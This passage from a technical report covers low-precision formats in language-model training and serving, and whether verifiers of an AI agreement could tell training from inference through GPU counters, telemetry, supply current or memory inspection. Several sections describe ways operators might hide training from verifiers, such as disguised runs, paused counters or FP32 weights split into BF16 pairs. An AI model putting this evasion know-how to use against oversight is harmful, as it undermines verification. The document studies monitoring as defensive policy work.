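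DeepSeek went furthest with V4, generating rollouts with the same FP4 weights it serves to customers. It also wrote its own multiplication routines to give bit-for-bit identical results in pretraining, post-training and inference. NVIDIA's standard library could not guarantee this, because its result for a token can depend on which other tokens the chip is processing at the same time.

A test with an 8-billion-weight model suggests that training with the serving format preserves more accuracy than rounding afterwards. In *QATFactory* (2026), the model averaged 52.1% on five sets of mathematics problems after reinforcement learning in BF16. Rounding it to NVFP4 lowered this to 48.1%. A model trained with NVFP4 rounding throughout scored 50.8%, recovering about two thirds of the loss.

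The NVFP4 run was also 1.23 times as fast, because generation took 28.3 seconds per step instead of 37.5. If nothing else in the step changed, generation accounted for about three quarters of the original step time. Someone who checked such a job at a random moment would usually see a chip running inference in an inference format, although the job as a whole was training.

Matching generation to training is harder in 4 bits than in 16. *TRACE* (2026) reports 50 steps of reinforcement learning on a Qwen model with 2.4 trillion weights, using NVFP4 for both the weights and the cache during generation. With ordinary quantization-aware training, the largest difference in log-probability stayed near 2.9, meaning that generation and training gave some token probabilities that differed by a factor of about 18. The average reward fell from about 0.75 to 0.59. The paper's own method kept the difference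 near 0.95, a factor of about 2.6, as did a run that generated text in BF16. But 50 steps is a short trial. In the FP16 experiments, BF16 made the 3-billion-weight model unstable only after about 150 steps.

### Fine-tuning a frozen 4-bit model

Developers can also fine-tune a model without changing its original weights. *Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) freezes each weight matrix, trains two thin matrices, and adds their product to the frozen one. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and thin matrices 32 columns wide, the trainable numbers amount to 1.6% of the frozen ones. QLoRA, a widely used variant, stores the frozen weights in 4 bits each and the thin matrices in higher precision.

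For a 7-billion-weight model, the frozen weights take up 3.5 gigabytes. Thin matrices in those proportions add about 1.5 gigabytes, even with FP32 master weights and FP32 Adam averages. The total is 5 gigabytes before activations and gradients, while the same model needs 7 gigabytes for inference in INT8 and 98 for conventional training. A verifier who looked for the memory that master weights and optimizer state usually take up would probably miss such a job, though an agreement is unlikely to restrict this kind of fine-tuning.

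### Formats by workload

Pretraining and serving now share most of their formats. The table gives one documented example of each combination, or a dash where this report has none.

| Format | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning | Other fine-tuning | Serving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 master weights | *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* | *DeepSeek-V4* | *DeepSeek-V4* | – |
| FP16 | Narang and colleagues, in 2017 | Both halves: *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* | – | – |
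| BF16 | Llama 3.1, according to *low precision training* | Both halves: *QATFactory* | Short runs: *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* | Sensitive layers: *Transforms for LLM Quantization* |
| FP8 | *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* | Both halves: *A.X K2 Technical Report* | *DeepSeek-V4* | DeepSeek-V3: DeepSeek |
| MXFP4 | *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* | Generation: *DeepSeek-V4* | Kimi K3: NVIDIA | *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* |
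| NVFP4 | *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | Generation: *TRACE* | – | *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery* |
| INT4 | – | Generation: *Miles v0.1* | Kimi K2 Thinking: Moonshot AI | Kimi K2 Thinking: Moonshot AI |

INT4 is the only format in the table with no example in pretraining, though it appears in post-training. Only the FP32 master weights have no use in serving. A few FP32 numbers don't prove that training took place, since SemiAnalysis lists FP32 among the formats in DeepSeek-V4's released files.

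## Which parts of training still need high precision, and could they go?

Training has to keep a running total of many tiny weight updates, and both DeepSeek and NVIDIA kept that total in FP32 for their 8-bit and 4-bit models. Applying these updates accounts for roughly a millionth of the arithmetic in a typical training step, but the numbers needed take up about twelve times as much memory as FP8 weights. Researchers have trained models with up to 6.7 billion weights without keeping this total in FP32, though only in short runs.

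### What FP8 and FP4 recipes leave in higher precision

The table shows which parts of training DeepSeek kept in 16 or 32 bits for DeepSeek-V3, and which parts NVIDIA did for the 12-billion-weight model in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*.

| Part | DeepSeek-V3 (FP8) | NVIDIA's model (FP4) | Also in inference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding and output head | BF16 or FP32 | BF16 or FP32 | Yes |
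| Normalisation | BF16 or FP32 | BF16 or FP32 | Yes |
| Attention, including softmax | BF16 or FP32 | BF16 or FP32 | Yes |
| Gating modules | BF16 or FP32 | None in this model | Yes |
| Linear layers in the first two and last eight blocks | FP8 | BF16 | Yes, forward pass only |
| Weight gradients, added up over a batch | FP32 | FP32 | No |
| Adam's two averages | BF16 | FP32 | No |
| Master weights | FP32 | FP32 | No |

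*NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) gives NVIDIA's reasons for keeping several other layers in higher precision. In the smallest Nemotron 3 model, NVFP4 rounded as many as 40% of the values in the Mamba output layers to zero, so NVIDIA's engineers kept those layers in MXFP8. They also left certain projections between the experts and the rest of the network in BF16 because they hardly affect the time per training step.

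Attention can run partly in 4 bits. The chip compares a *query* from each token with a *key* from every earlier token to get scores. The softmax function turns these scores into proportions that sum to one, which the chip uses to average the tokens' *values*. In *Full-Stack FP4*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran the comparison in NVFP4 but left the averaging, where FP4 caused much larger errors, in BF16. Four of attention's seven matrix products, counting those in the backward pass, ran in 4 bits.

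The last layers are harder to train in low precision. Ding and colleagues avoided full BF16 layers by adding a small BF16 correction to each linear layer, which increased the number of weights by about 3%. After 64 billion tokens, their 3-billion-weight model had a loss 0.84% higher than the BF16 version's. But the model that Agrusa and colleagues trained without BF16 layers didn't diverge until about 300 billion tokens, so a run of 64 billion is too short to show that the correction solves the problem.

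### The update's share of the arithmetic

Training a dense model takes about 6 operations per weight per token, made up of about three multiplications, each followed by an addition. This count leaves out attention and normalisation, which would make the weight update's share of the operations slightly smaller still.

The update happens once per step, however many tokens the step covers. For AdamW, a common version of Adam that also shrinks each weight slightly at every step, the operations for one weight are:

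$$
\begin{aligned}
m &\leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\,g && \text{3 operations}\\
v &\leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\,g^2 && \text{4 operations}\\
\hat m &= \frac{m}{1-\beta_1^t}, \quad \hat v = \frac{v}{1-\beta_2^t} && \text{2 operations}\\
w &\leftarrow w - \eta\left(\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon} + \lambda w\right) && \text{7 operations}
\end{aligned}
$$

Here *g* is the gradient, *m* and *v* are the two running averages, *t* is the step number and η is the learning rate. The constants β₁ and β₂ set how slowly the averages change, λ sets how fast the weights shrink, and ε prevents division by zero. The update takes 16 operations per weight. With 16 million tokens per step, the forward and backward passes take 96 million operations per weight, so the update accounts for one in every 6 million operations.

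In a mixture of experts, each token uses only some of the weights, but the update covers all of them. The ratio becomes

$$
\frac{6 \times \text{tokens per step} \times \text{active weights}}{16 \times \text{total weights}}
$$

| Model | Tokens per step | Active share of weights | Update's share of operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense example | 16 million | 100% | 1 in 6 million |
| NVIDIA's 12-billion-weight model | 6 million | 100% | 1 in 2.3 million |
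| Nemotron 3 Nano | 25 million | 10% | 1 in 960,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63 million | 5.5% | 1 in 1.3 million |

The weight update takes a larger share of training time than of training operations. For each weight, the chip does 16 operations, but it also has to read 16 bytes (the weight, its gradient and the two averages, all in FP32) and write 12 bytes back, so memory speed is likely to limit the update more than arithmetic does.

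A different optimizer can greatly change the count. DeepSeek used *Muon* for most of the weights in *DeepSeek-V4*. Muon treats each weight matrix as a whole and typically runs five rounds of matrix multiplication on the averaged gradient, which make the update about equally strong in every direction. For a 2,048 × 7,168 matrix, the size used in DeepSeek-V3's experts, this takes about 47,000 operations per weight, nearly 3,000 times as many as AdamW. If a model with DeepSeek-V3's proportions were trained on 94.4 million tokens per step, as the larger V4 model was, the update would take about one operation in 670.

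But Muon's extra operations do not need 32 bits. Ding and colleagues ran them in NVFP4 for Root, a variant of Muon. On one RTX 5090 graphics card, they ran 2.5 to 2.8 times as fast as in BF16. Clipping outliers and adjusting the method's constants to the shape of each matrix reduced the numerical error from about 10% to about 3%.

### The update's share of the memory

FP32 master weights and two FP32 averages take up 12 bytes per weight, compared with 1 byte per weight for inference in FP8. If the software splits each training step into several smaller batches, adding up the gradients in FP32 takes another 4 bytes per weight. These figures leave out activations, the inference cache and any duplicate copies of the model.

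A mixture of experts has the same 12-to-1 ratio, because inference also has to hold every expert in memory. But it needs much more memory relative to its computation. DeepSeek-V3 has 18 times as many weights as it uses for each token, so it stores about 18 times as much optimizer data as a dense model that does the same work per token. *ECO* (Nikdan, Zandieh and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google Research and the Institute of Science and Technology Austria, notes that master weights and optimizer state dominate peak memory in such models. This holds when the software recomputes activations instead of storing them and does not add up gradients over several batches.

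Developers therefore have a practical reason to shrink this data, quite apart from any agreement on AI.

### What training has to store

Training needs some way to keep updates that are too small to change a low-precision weight. The software can store the missing digits separately, use stochastic rounding, or make the updates large enough to change the weight.

None of these remedies requires FP32. NVIDIA's 12-billion-weight model ended training with updates that were usually no larger than about 0.0000045. For a weight near 0.02, a format needs 11 fraction bits to register an update of that size, one more than FP16 has. Registering updates a hundred times smaller takes 18 fraction bits, or 27 bits with the sign and an 8-bit exponent. FP32, the next standard size above 16 bits, has 23 fraction bits.

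According to Nikdan and colleagues, a 2024 method called Collage replaces the FP32 copy of each weight with two BF16 numbers that together hold its digits. For a weight of 0.02, one would hold 0.020020 and the other the remainder, about −0.0000195. An update of 0.000001 would be lost if the chip added it to 0.020020, but it is large enough to change the remainder. For a weight of that size, the pair can register updates down to about 0.0000001. It uses as much memory as an FP32 number, but a search for FP32 arrays wouldn't find it.

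Gradients have a similar requirement, because the software adds up many small contributions before each update. If the total has too few digits, training can diverge, as NVIDIA found when it traced a divergence in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* to BF16 sums. This requirement also concerns how the chip adds, so stochastic rounding or a second BF16 number might meet it too.

### Master weights in BF16

In *Stochastic Rounding for LLM Training*, Ozkara, Yu and Park (2025) kept the weights, gradients and both of Adam's averages in BF16 and rounded each weight update at random. They compared this with ordinary mixed precision and with plain BF16, which rounds every update to the nearest BF16 value, and tuned the learning rate separately for each method.

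| Weights in the model | Mixed precision with FP32 | BF16, stochastic rounding | BF16, round to nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 14.45 | 14.07 | 16.38 |
| 1.3 billion | 10.48 | 10.46 | 11.81 |
| 6.7 billion | 10.11 | 10.05 | 11.64 |

The numbers are perplexities, so lower is better. For the largest model, memory use fell by 21%. Training was 1.54 times as fast as with the mixed-precision setting built into PyTorch, a widely used training library. It was only 1.03 times as fast as with a more efficient setting that already did most of its computation in BF16.

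When several chips hold copies of the same weights, the method requires them to use the same random numbers, or the copies drift apart. It also worked best with a learning rate two to four times the usual default. Three of the five models diverged when trained in mixed precision at the rate that worked best for stochastic rounding.

The reason for the higher learning rate is that random rounding works poorly when updates are tiny. In a small simulation, FP32 training reached the minimum in 4,600 steps. BF16 with stochastic rounding took 7,700 on average when the learning rate fell to 0.00001, but matched FP32 when it stopped at 0.00005. Ozkara and colleagues also showed that training with very small steps behaves as if it were minimising a slightly different loss:

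$$
F(x) + \frac{1}{4}\sum_i \Delta_i \left|\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\right|
$$

*F* is the original loss and Δᵢ is the gap between representable values near weight *i*. The extra term does not vanish as the learning rate falls. Its size depends on the format, and the gaps in E4M3 are 16 times as wide as those in BF16.

This method still uses some FP32 arithmetic, but it keeps no FP32 values in memory between steps. For stochastic rounding, the chip briefly converts the weight to FP32, adds random noise to the extra digits and cuts them off. Amazon's Trainium chips have stochastic rounding built in, and *Training LLMs with MXFP4* puts its overhead at less than 2% of a BF16 matrix multiplication.

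Rounding to nearest without an FP32 copy of the weights remains risky because it can erase small updates. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026) describes this problem in models that control robots. Fine-tuning is especially vulnerable because it usually makes small changes to weights that are already large.

### Master weights in 8 bits

Storing the weights only in FP8 is much harder. Nikdan and colleagues trained six models, the largest with 800 million weights, on 100 tokens per weight. They stored the linear layers' weights in E4M3 and left the embedding and output layers alone. These are the results for the largest model:

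| How the weights are stored | Rounding of weights | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 master copy, BF16 arithmetic | To nearest | 2.5306 |
| FP32 master copy, FP8 forward pass | To nearest | 2.5343 |
| FP8 only | To nearest | Diverged |
| FP8 only | Stochastic | 2.9471 |
| FP8 only, with ECO | To nearest | 2.6046 |
| FP8 only, with ECO | Stochastic | 2.5399 |

Stochastic rounding alone was not enough in 8 bits. The loss still rose by 2.3% for the smallest model, which had 30 million weights, and by 16% for the largest.

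ECO, short for Error-Compensating Optimizer, saves what rounding removes. After each update, the software rounds the new weight to FP8 and calculates the part that rounding removed, *e*. It then adds a scaled version of *e* to the running average of past gradients, *m*. For gradient descent with momentum, a simpler optimizer than Adam that keeps only this one average, the rule is:

$$
m \leftarrow m + \frac{1}{\eta}\left(1 - \frac{1}{\beta}\right)e
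$$

Every later update uses *m*, so the lost part comes back gradually. If β is 0.9, the next update includes 10% of it, the one after that 9%, and so on until the optimizer has applied all of it. The rule relies on rounding errors being nearly the same from one step to the next, which Nikdan and colleagues confirmed on their smallest model. An exact rule would also have to store the previous error, which would use up the memory the method saves.

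Stochastic rounding is still important. For example, if an E4M3 weight of 0.01953 receives a steady update of 0.000001 per step and there is a master copy, the rounded weight first moves after about 1,000 steps. With ECO and rounding to nearest, each step adds back only about a tenth of the accumulated rounding error, so the weight does not move until that error is ten times as large, after nearly 10,000 steps. With stochastic rounding, the weight has a small chance of moving at every step.

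ECO still needs some high precision because it keeps the lost digits in an FP32 average, but training needs that average anyway. Memory falls from 12 bytes per weight to 9. ECO also worked when Nikdan and colleagues fine-tuned a 16-billion-parameter mixture of experts with its weights stored in INT4. The model scored within one percentage point of the versions with a master copy on all six tests, while training with neither a master copy nor ECO diverged.

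A mathematical result in the same paper helps explain why simply dropping the master copy fails. Nikdan and colleagues analysed a parabola-shaped loss with curvature *L* and rounding noise of variance σ². They calculated the average squared gradient at the end of training as the learning rate η approaches zero. This value would be zero at the exact minimum.

| Method | Remaining squared gradient |
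|---|---|
| FP32 master weights | *L*²σ² |
| ECO | *L*²σ² / (1 − β²) |
| No master copy, no compensation | Grows in proportion to 1/η |

Even master weights leave some error, because the model computes with rounded weights. ECO's error is 5.3 times as large when β is 0.9. Without compensation, each rounding adds error to the weight, and the gradient corrects it with a strength proportional to the learning rate. Lowering the learning rate therefore weakens the correction without making the rounding errors smaller.

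This last result probably overstates the problem for stochastic rounding, because it assumes the noise is the same size at every step. A weight that already has a representable value usually doesn't change when its update is tiny, so the noise shrinks with the learning rate. Ozkara and colleagues' formula accounts for this, and its penalty levels off instead of growing without limit. Either way, developers cannot remove the error by lowering the learning rate, which is how they normally finish a run.

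In *M+Adam*, Liang, Loeschcke and colleagues (2026) tried to make updates large enough not to be rounded away. They noticed that Adam's updates vanish mostly on large weights, where the gaps between representable numbers are widest. Their optimizer adds a second update that multiplies the weight by a factor close to one. This multiplication alone cannot move a weight away from zero or change its sign, so they kept Adam's ordinary update too.

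They tested models with 60 million to 1 billion weights, stored in BF16, FP8 or NVFP4. They report better results than AdamW in the same formats, without using stochastic rounding. However, the method needs extra memory for a third running average.

### Optimizer state in 8 and 4 bits

Running averages lose small changes in the same way as weights. Suppose Adam's average of squared gradients is 1 and β₂ is 0.999. Each step moves the average a thousandth of the way to the new squared gradient. The gap above 1 in BF16 is about 0.0078, and an increase of less than half that is rounded away, so the average stays at 1 until the squared gradient reaches nearly 5. With β₂ at 0.95, which DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-V3, a squared gradient of 1.08 is enough to raise the average.

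This may be part of why DeepSeek could store both averages in BF16 without a visible loss of quality, the largest documented case of low-precision optimizer state. *Understanding Quantization of Optimizer States in LLM Pre-training* (2026) examines the same stalling and proposes resetting the averages periodically. The resets add almost no work, and training with FP8 weights did not converge without them.

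Researchers have stored optimizer averages in 8 bits for longer than they have trained without master weights. *MuonQ* (2026) traces stable 8-bit Adam averages to a 2022 paper that gave each block of values its own scale, and later work reached 4 bits. Nikdan and colleagues write that the average of gradients usually tolerates low precision better than the average of squared gradients. Muon keeps only the average of gradients, and *Effective Quantization of Muon Optimizer States* (2025) reports that an 8-bit version matched full precision on models with up to 2.7 billion weights.

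Adam's average of squared gradients is harder to store in low precision because squaring widens the range of values. In a block of FP4 values, a gradient one tenth the size of the largest stays nonzero, but its square is one hundredth the size of the largest square and rounds to zero. Adam divides by the square root of this average, so wrongly rounding it to zero can produce an enormous update. *StoSignSGD* (2026) describes runs that stored every optimizer buffer in NVFP4. AdamW diverged within a few hundred steps at every model size because its squared-gradient average became zero. An optimizer based mainly on the signs of the gradients avoided the problem.

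Ding and colleagues got AdamW to work in NVFP4 by transforming its running average of squared gradients before storing it. They took the square root, subtracted the mean of each group of 256 values and applied a Hadamard transform. In one test, this reduced the storage error from 0.0116 to 0.0053. When they left out any one of the three steps while training a model with about a billion weights, the run quickly became unstable. The stored average takes 5.06 bits per weight instead of 32.

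They combined this with BF16 master weights and kept no FP32 copy. With AdamW, each weight and its two moving averages take up about 3.3 bytes, a little over a quarter of the conventional amount.

### From small tests to full-scale runs

| Approach | Stored weights | Adam's averages | Bytes per weight | Example run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | FP32 | FP32 | 12 | 12 billion weights, 10 trillion tokens |
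| DeepSeek-V3 | FP32 | BF16 | 8 | 671 billion weights, 14.8 trillion tokens |
| Nikdan and colleagues | FP8 | FP32 | 9 | 800 million weights, 80 billion tokens |
| Ozkara and colleagues | BF16 | BF16 | 6 | 6.7 billion weights, 20 billion tokens |
| Ding and colleagues | BF16 | NVFP4 | About 3.3 | 3 billion weights, 64 billion tokens |

The example runs without an FP32 copy trained on 125 to 740 times fewer tokens than those with one. There seems to be no published run near the scale of DeepSeek-V3 without one. DeepSeek took the less risky step of shrinking only the averages.

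There is no evidence from the end of long runs, when updates are smallest and these methods should struggle most. ECO's penalty compared with BF16 training also rose slowly with model size, from 0.24% at 30 million weights to 0.37% at 800 million. These results do not suggest a sudden failure, but they cannot rule one out. Nemotron 3 Ultra's BF16 gradient sums did not cause a divergence until about 8 trillion tokens, 100 times the length of the table's longest run without FP32 master weights.

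## Can a verifier see what precision a chip is using, and would it help?

Monitoring software for recent NVIDIA chips can show how much time a chip spends on 16-bit and 8-bit multiplication, so a verifier who trusted the software could learn much about what precision the chip is using. Power measurements don't show number formats directly, but researchers in 2026 used power and other general readings to tell training from other work with 97% to 98% accuracy. Knowing the precision would add little, because training and inference now share most of their formats.

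### Activity counters for each format

NVIDIA's chips have counters that record how busy each part of the chip is. Two NVIDIA programs read these counters: NVML, a software library that reports on the GPUs in one machine, and DCGM, which monitors whole data centres. *GPM Enums*, part of the NVML documentation, lists metrics for the percentage of time a chip spends on several types of matrix operation, under labels such as HMMA and IMMA. The *DCGM Metrics Reference*, a guide from the Kempner Institute, an AI research institute at Harvard, explains which formats the DCGM counters cover.

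| Counter | Formats |
|---|---|
| HMMA | FP16 and BF16 |
| QMMA | FP8 |
| IMMA | INT8 |
| DMMA | FP32 and TF32, a shortened version of FP32 |
| DFMA | FP64, a 64-bit format common in scientific computing |

So FP8 has its own counter, but none of these five is labelled FP4. FP4 multiplications might count as FP8, or only toward the total for all matrix operations. A verifier with a Blackwell chip could find out by running a known FP4 job and watching which readings change.

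FP16 and BF16 share a counter, so a verifier could not tell them apart. The counters also record the precision used for multiplication, not storage. If a chip stores weights in FP4 but converts them to FP8 before multiplying, as DeepSeek-V4's training software does, it should register as doing FP8 work.

A verifier who took 16-bit arithmetic as a sign of training could also suspect the wrong chip, because a chip serving a model can spend more of its multiplication time in 16 bits than one training a model. At peak speed, a GB200 chip using NVIDIA's FP4 training method would spend about 43% of that time in BF16. When the same chip serves gpt-oss-120b, about 30% of the weights used for each token are in 16 bits. FP4 runs four times as fast as BF16 on this chip, so if it multiplied the rest of the weights in FP4, it would spend about 63% of its multiplication time in 16 bits.

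NVIDIA's *GPM Functions* says NVML calculates these percentages from two samples, and only on Hopper or newer chips. These chips have FP8 hardware, so NVML reports precision formats only on chips that let operators save money by training in FP8.

A verifier would also need the operator's cooperation to read the counters. NVIDIA's *GPU Profiling Metrics*, a guide for its Run:ai software, describes them as an advanced feature that an administrator has to enable. According to NVIDIA's *Field Identifiers*, DCGM may list a measurement that a particular GPU or driver does not support. An administrator can also pause collection for a whole machine, which NVIDIA says leaves the readings blank. The verifier would notice blank readings but might not notice false ones.

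Heim and colleagues thought cloud companies could collect these counters with existing tools, but noted that companies do not usually monitor individual customers so closely and would have to explain the practice in their terms of service. Collecting them would be harder on *bare-metal* machines, where the customer controls all the software.

They also mentioned that knowing the format would help a verifier count operations, which doesn't depend on telling training from inference. If an agreement limits the total number of operations, knowing that a GB200's matrix units were busy half the time isn't enough to work out the total. The verifier would also need the format, because the chip could have done four times as many operations in FP4 as in BF16.

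### General telemetry

Other NVML readings don't show which number format a chip is using, but they can still reveal training. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded nine of them once a second: how busy the processor and memory were, how much memory was in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and data traffic to and from the rest of the computer.

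They collected these readings from 1,404 runs on nine types of NVIDIA GPU, including 867 training runs and 352 inference runs. They trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, to detect whether a GPU was training a model. It classified 98.2% of 30-second windows correctly, catching 98.9% of the training windows and wrongly flagging 3.1% of the others as training.

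The classifier first identifies machine learning jobs, then detects training from the shape and rhythm of the readings, ignoring their absolute levels. It could therefore detect a change of format only indirectly, for instance if FP8 made each training step shorter.

Rahman and Tajdari also tried to hide training in 20 ways. When the classifier was trained on other disguises but not the one being tested, it detected 92.2% of the disguised training on average, with 43% for the hardest disguise and 100% for several others. For training spread over several GPUs, it detected at least 99.6%. These results assume that the operator cannot falsify the readings. Preventing that would require special protection in the hardware, and counters for individual formats would need the same protection.

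Rahman and Tajdari specify a training format only in a side experiment on *arithmetic intensity*, the number of operations a chip does per byte it moves to or from memory. They measured it for FP32 matrix arithmetic as a reference for training, then for 286 non-training configurations, including 18 that varied the quantization. Of the 286, 101 fell within the training range, and the arithmetic intensity of reading a prompt in FP32 during inference matched that of training almost exactly. A verifier therefore could not rely on arithmetic intensity alone to identify training. The paper reports no training in FP8 or FP4.

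Low-precision training makes energy use a weaker sign of training. Rahman and Tajdari argue that training needs about three times as much energy per token as inference, because the backward pass takes twice as much computation as the forward pass. This holds only if both use the same precision. If a chip drew the same power in every format and reached its peak speed, training in FP8 would use 1.5 times as much energy per token as inference in BF16, and training in FP4 only 0.75 times as much. Real speedups are smaller, so the difference would not shrink this far. A verifier who saw only power readings would also not know the number of tokens, and so could not calculate the energy used per token.

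### Supply current

A verifier can avoid relying on the operator's software by measuring the current a chip draws. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cable of one NVIDIA H200 and sampled the current ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 open models, with 4 to 21 billion weights, and 25 other jobs. Their random forest distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. Always guessing the most common class would have been right about 55% of the time.

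They trained the classifier only on features that do not depend on signal strength, so it would not detect a change to FP8 if FP8 arithmetic simply drew more or less power than BF16. Their data included plain matrix multiplication in FP16, BF16 and INT8, but they labelled these jobs as non-AI computing and did not test whether the current revealed the format.

The clearest sign of training was the weight update. The chip probably spends much of it waiting for memory, so its signal becomes quieter for a moment. Gargiulo and Kulp added a separate test for this dip:

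$$
\text{depth} = 1 - \frac{\text{lowest average signal over 20 milliseconds}}{\text{median signal over the recording}}
$$

For example, a median of 10 units and a lowest average of 3.2 give a depth of 0.68, which is typical of the hardest disguise tested. The test changes the classifier's output from inference to training if the depth exceeds a threshold (between 0.32 and 0.47, depending on the classifier) and at least half of the signal's power during the dip lies below 10 kilohertz. The second condition excludes moments when the chip is idle.

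Without this test, a classifier trained on three other disguises caught the hardest one 48% to 88% of the time. The test raised this to between 98% and 100%. The classifier caught the other three disguises at least 99% of the time without the test. Gargiulo and Kulp set the threshold so that the test added no false alarms on their own recordings, but it added a few on recordings they had not used to set the threshold.

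Number formats could affect this test because they determine how much data the update moves. For a model with 8 billion weights, an update entirely in FP32 moves about 28 bytes per weight, or 224 gigabytes. The H200 can move at most about 4.8 terabytes a second to and from its memory, so the update takes at least 47 milliseconds. An update entirely in BF16 would take at least 23 milliseconds, only slightly longer than the 20 milliseconds over which the test averages the signal.

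FP8 arithmetic in the forward and backward passes would have the opposite effect. Suppose a training step takes 1,000 milliseconds, 50 of them for the update. If FP8 makes the rest 1.4 times as fast, the step takes about 729 milliseconds, and the update's share rises from 5% to 6.9%. The dip would then come more often and might be easier to find. Nobody seems to have measured this.

### Comparing a chip with its declared work

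The two classifiers learned from examples of training. Scher and Thiergart suggested that inspectors could instead check the operator's code while the chips ran permitted jobs, record the chips' behaviour, and later look for behaviour that differed from the recordings. They listed precision among the readings that a state could probably fake, but thought that comparing readings with inspected runs would make cheating harder.

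*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* tests this idea on one H200. The detector learned only from recordings of the idle chip and of a small language model (168 million weights) answering prompts. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training hidden in five ways, and 0.6% of the windows in which the model was generating text.

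When the detector ran continuously, it raised an alarm only if three of five consecutive windows looked unfamiliar. It found all 188 hidden training episodes, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

An alarm means that the chip is doing undeclared work, which may not be training. The detector was in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared non-AI jobs. It also depends on complete and honest recordings of the permitted work. When the recordings left out idle time, it raised alarms for almost all idle time. When they contained training, it could raise no alarms during hidden training.

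Changing number formats could cause false alarms for the same reason. If an operator declared a model served in FP8 and later switched it to FP4, the chip's current might no longer match the recordings, and the inspectors would then have to record the new version. The detector only has to pick up the change in the chip's behaviour, not identify either format.

### Formats the classifiers did not cover

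| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp | *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Nine readings from NVML | Supply current | Supply current |
| Hardware | Nine GPU models, up to 8 GPUs per job | One H200 | One H200 |
| Main result | 98.2% accuracy | 97% accuracy | At least 99.9% of training windows flagged |
| Disguises absent from the classifier's examples | 43–100% caught | 48–100% caught, or at least 98% with the update test | At least 99.9% of windows flagged |
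| Training formats named | FP32, in a side experiment | None | None |
| Training in FP8 or FP4 | None reported | None reported | None reported |

Gargiulo and Kulp fully fine-tuned six models with 13 billion or more weights within the 141 gigabytes of memory on one H200. The conventional FP32 master weights and two FP32 averages would take up at least 156 gigabytes for each of these models, so the runs must have used smaller formats or an optimizer that keeps less data. The classifier still worked well, which is mildly encouraging, but this isn't evidence about FP8 or FP4 multiplication.

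A classifier can be very inaccurate in conditions it wasn't trained on. When Rahman and Tajdari trained theirs on one consumer GPU, its accuracy on data-centre GPUs often fell below 50%. When they trained it on eight GPU models, it was more than 99% accurate on a ninth. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* reports a similar problem with two classifiers built from Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings. One flagged 2.4% of the windows in which a new model was reading prompts, and the other flagged all of them. A classifier trained only on BF16 jobs might similarly fail on FP8 or FP4 training. Adding such jobs to its training data might solve the problem, but this would need to be tested.

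### Inspecting code and memory

An inspector who could read the code would see the number formats, since training programs specify them in their settings. The inspector would also see the backward pass and the weight update, and so would not need precision to identify training. Scher and Thiergart consider code inspection technically feasible within one to two years, but warn that it could expose secrets. The inspector would also have to verify that the chips were running the code they had been shown.

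Memory is harder to read because numbers are stored without a format label. In FP32, the value 0.02 takes up 32 bits. If an inspector reads those bits as two BF16 numbers, the first is about 0.0199, a plausible weight, and the second is about −150 trillion. If every second value in an array is this implausible when read as BF16, the array is probably FP32. This check would miss a pair of BF16 numbers that together replace an FP32 weight.

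Changes in memory are stronger evidence of training than number formats are, though precision affects how quickly the changes appear. Suppose weights near 0.02 receive steady updates of 0.000001 per step, and the inspector compares two copies of the memory taken 100 steps apart. Every FP32 master weight will have changed, but only about 5% of the weights in the E4M3 working copy will have. Inference changes no weights, so even 5% of billions would be obvious.

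Verifiers cannot yet routinely see what precision a chip is using. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that watching for weight changes was "not currently possible", and Scher and Thiergart estimated that it would take up to three years to develop. One proposal would attach a secure processor to each chip to save copies of its memory. A verifier could then look for weight changes directly and would learn little more from the number formats.

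### Published judgments

Scher and Thiergart rated numerical precision "Low" as a way to detect training. They accepted that low precision might help tell AI from other computing, but thought it unlikely to separate training from inference reliably, citing Inflection AI's FP8 training run. The evidence for their view has grown since their November 2024 report, which came a month before DeepSeek published its FP8 method.

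In their list of observable signs, Heim and colleagues had made the narrower claim that precision can distinguish AI from most scientific computing and possibly from gaming. They didn't say it can distinguish training from inference.

Both papers also cover other signs. Scher and Thiergart rated how feasible each would be to use, while Heim and colleagues estimated how hard each would be for a customer to avoid.

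| Sign | Scher and Thiergart: feasibility | Heim and colleagues: avoiding it |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical precision | Low | Possible, perhaps with a moderate loss of efficiency |
| Power draw | Medium | Possible, with a substantial loss |
| Chip utilisation | Medium | Possible, perhaps with a substantial loss |
| Traffic between servers | High | Possible, perhaps with a substantial loss |
| Changes to weights in memory | Medium | Difficult |
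| Number of chips | Low | Highly difficult or impossible |

Precision is the only sign in the table that Heim and colleagues thought a customer could avoid with a moderate loss. The papers disagree most about the number of chips as a sign, because they consider different kinds of cheater. A cloud company knows how many chips each customer has rented, but a state that runs its own data centres can divide up its work as it likes.

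### How much a precision cue changes the odds

Suppose a data centre runs 1,000 jobs, of which 100 are training and 900 are inference. Heavy 16-bit arithmetic appears in 40% of the inference jobs and, at first, in 95% of the training jobs. Later, some training jobs move to lower precision, and the share of training jobs with heavy 16-bit arithmetic falls to 50%. These numbers are invented for illustration.

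| | Sign appears in 95% of training | Sign appears in 50% of training |
|---|---|---|
| Training jobs with the sign | 95 | 50 |
| Inference jobs with the sign | 360 | 360 |
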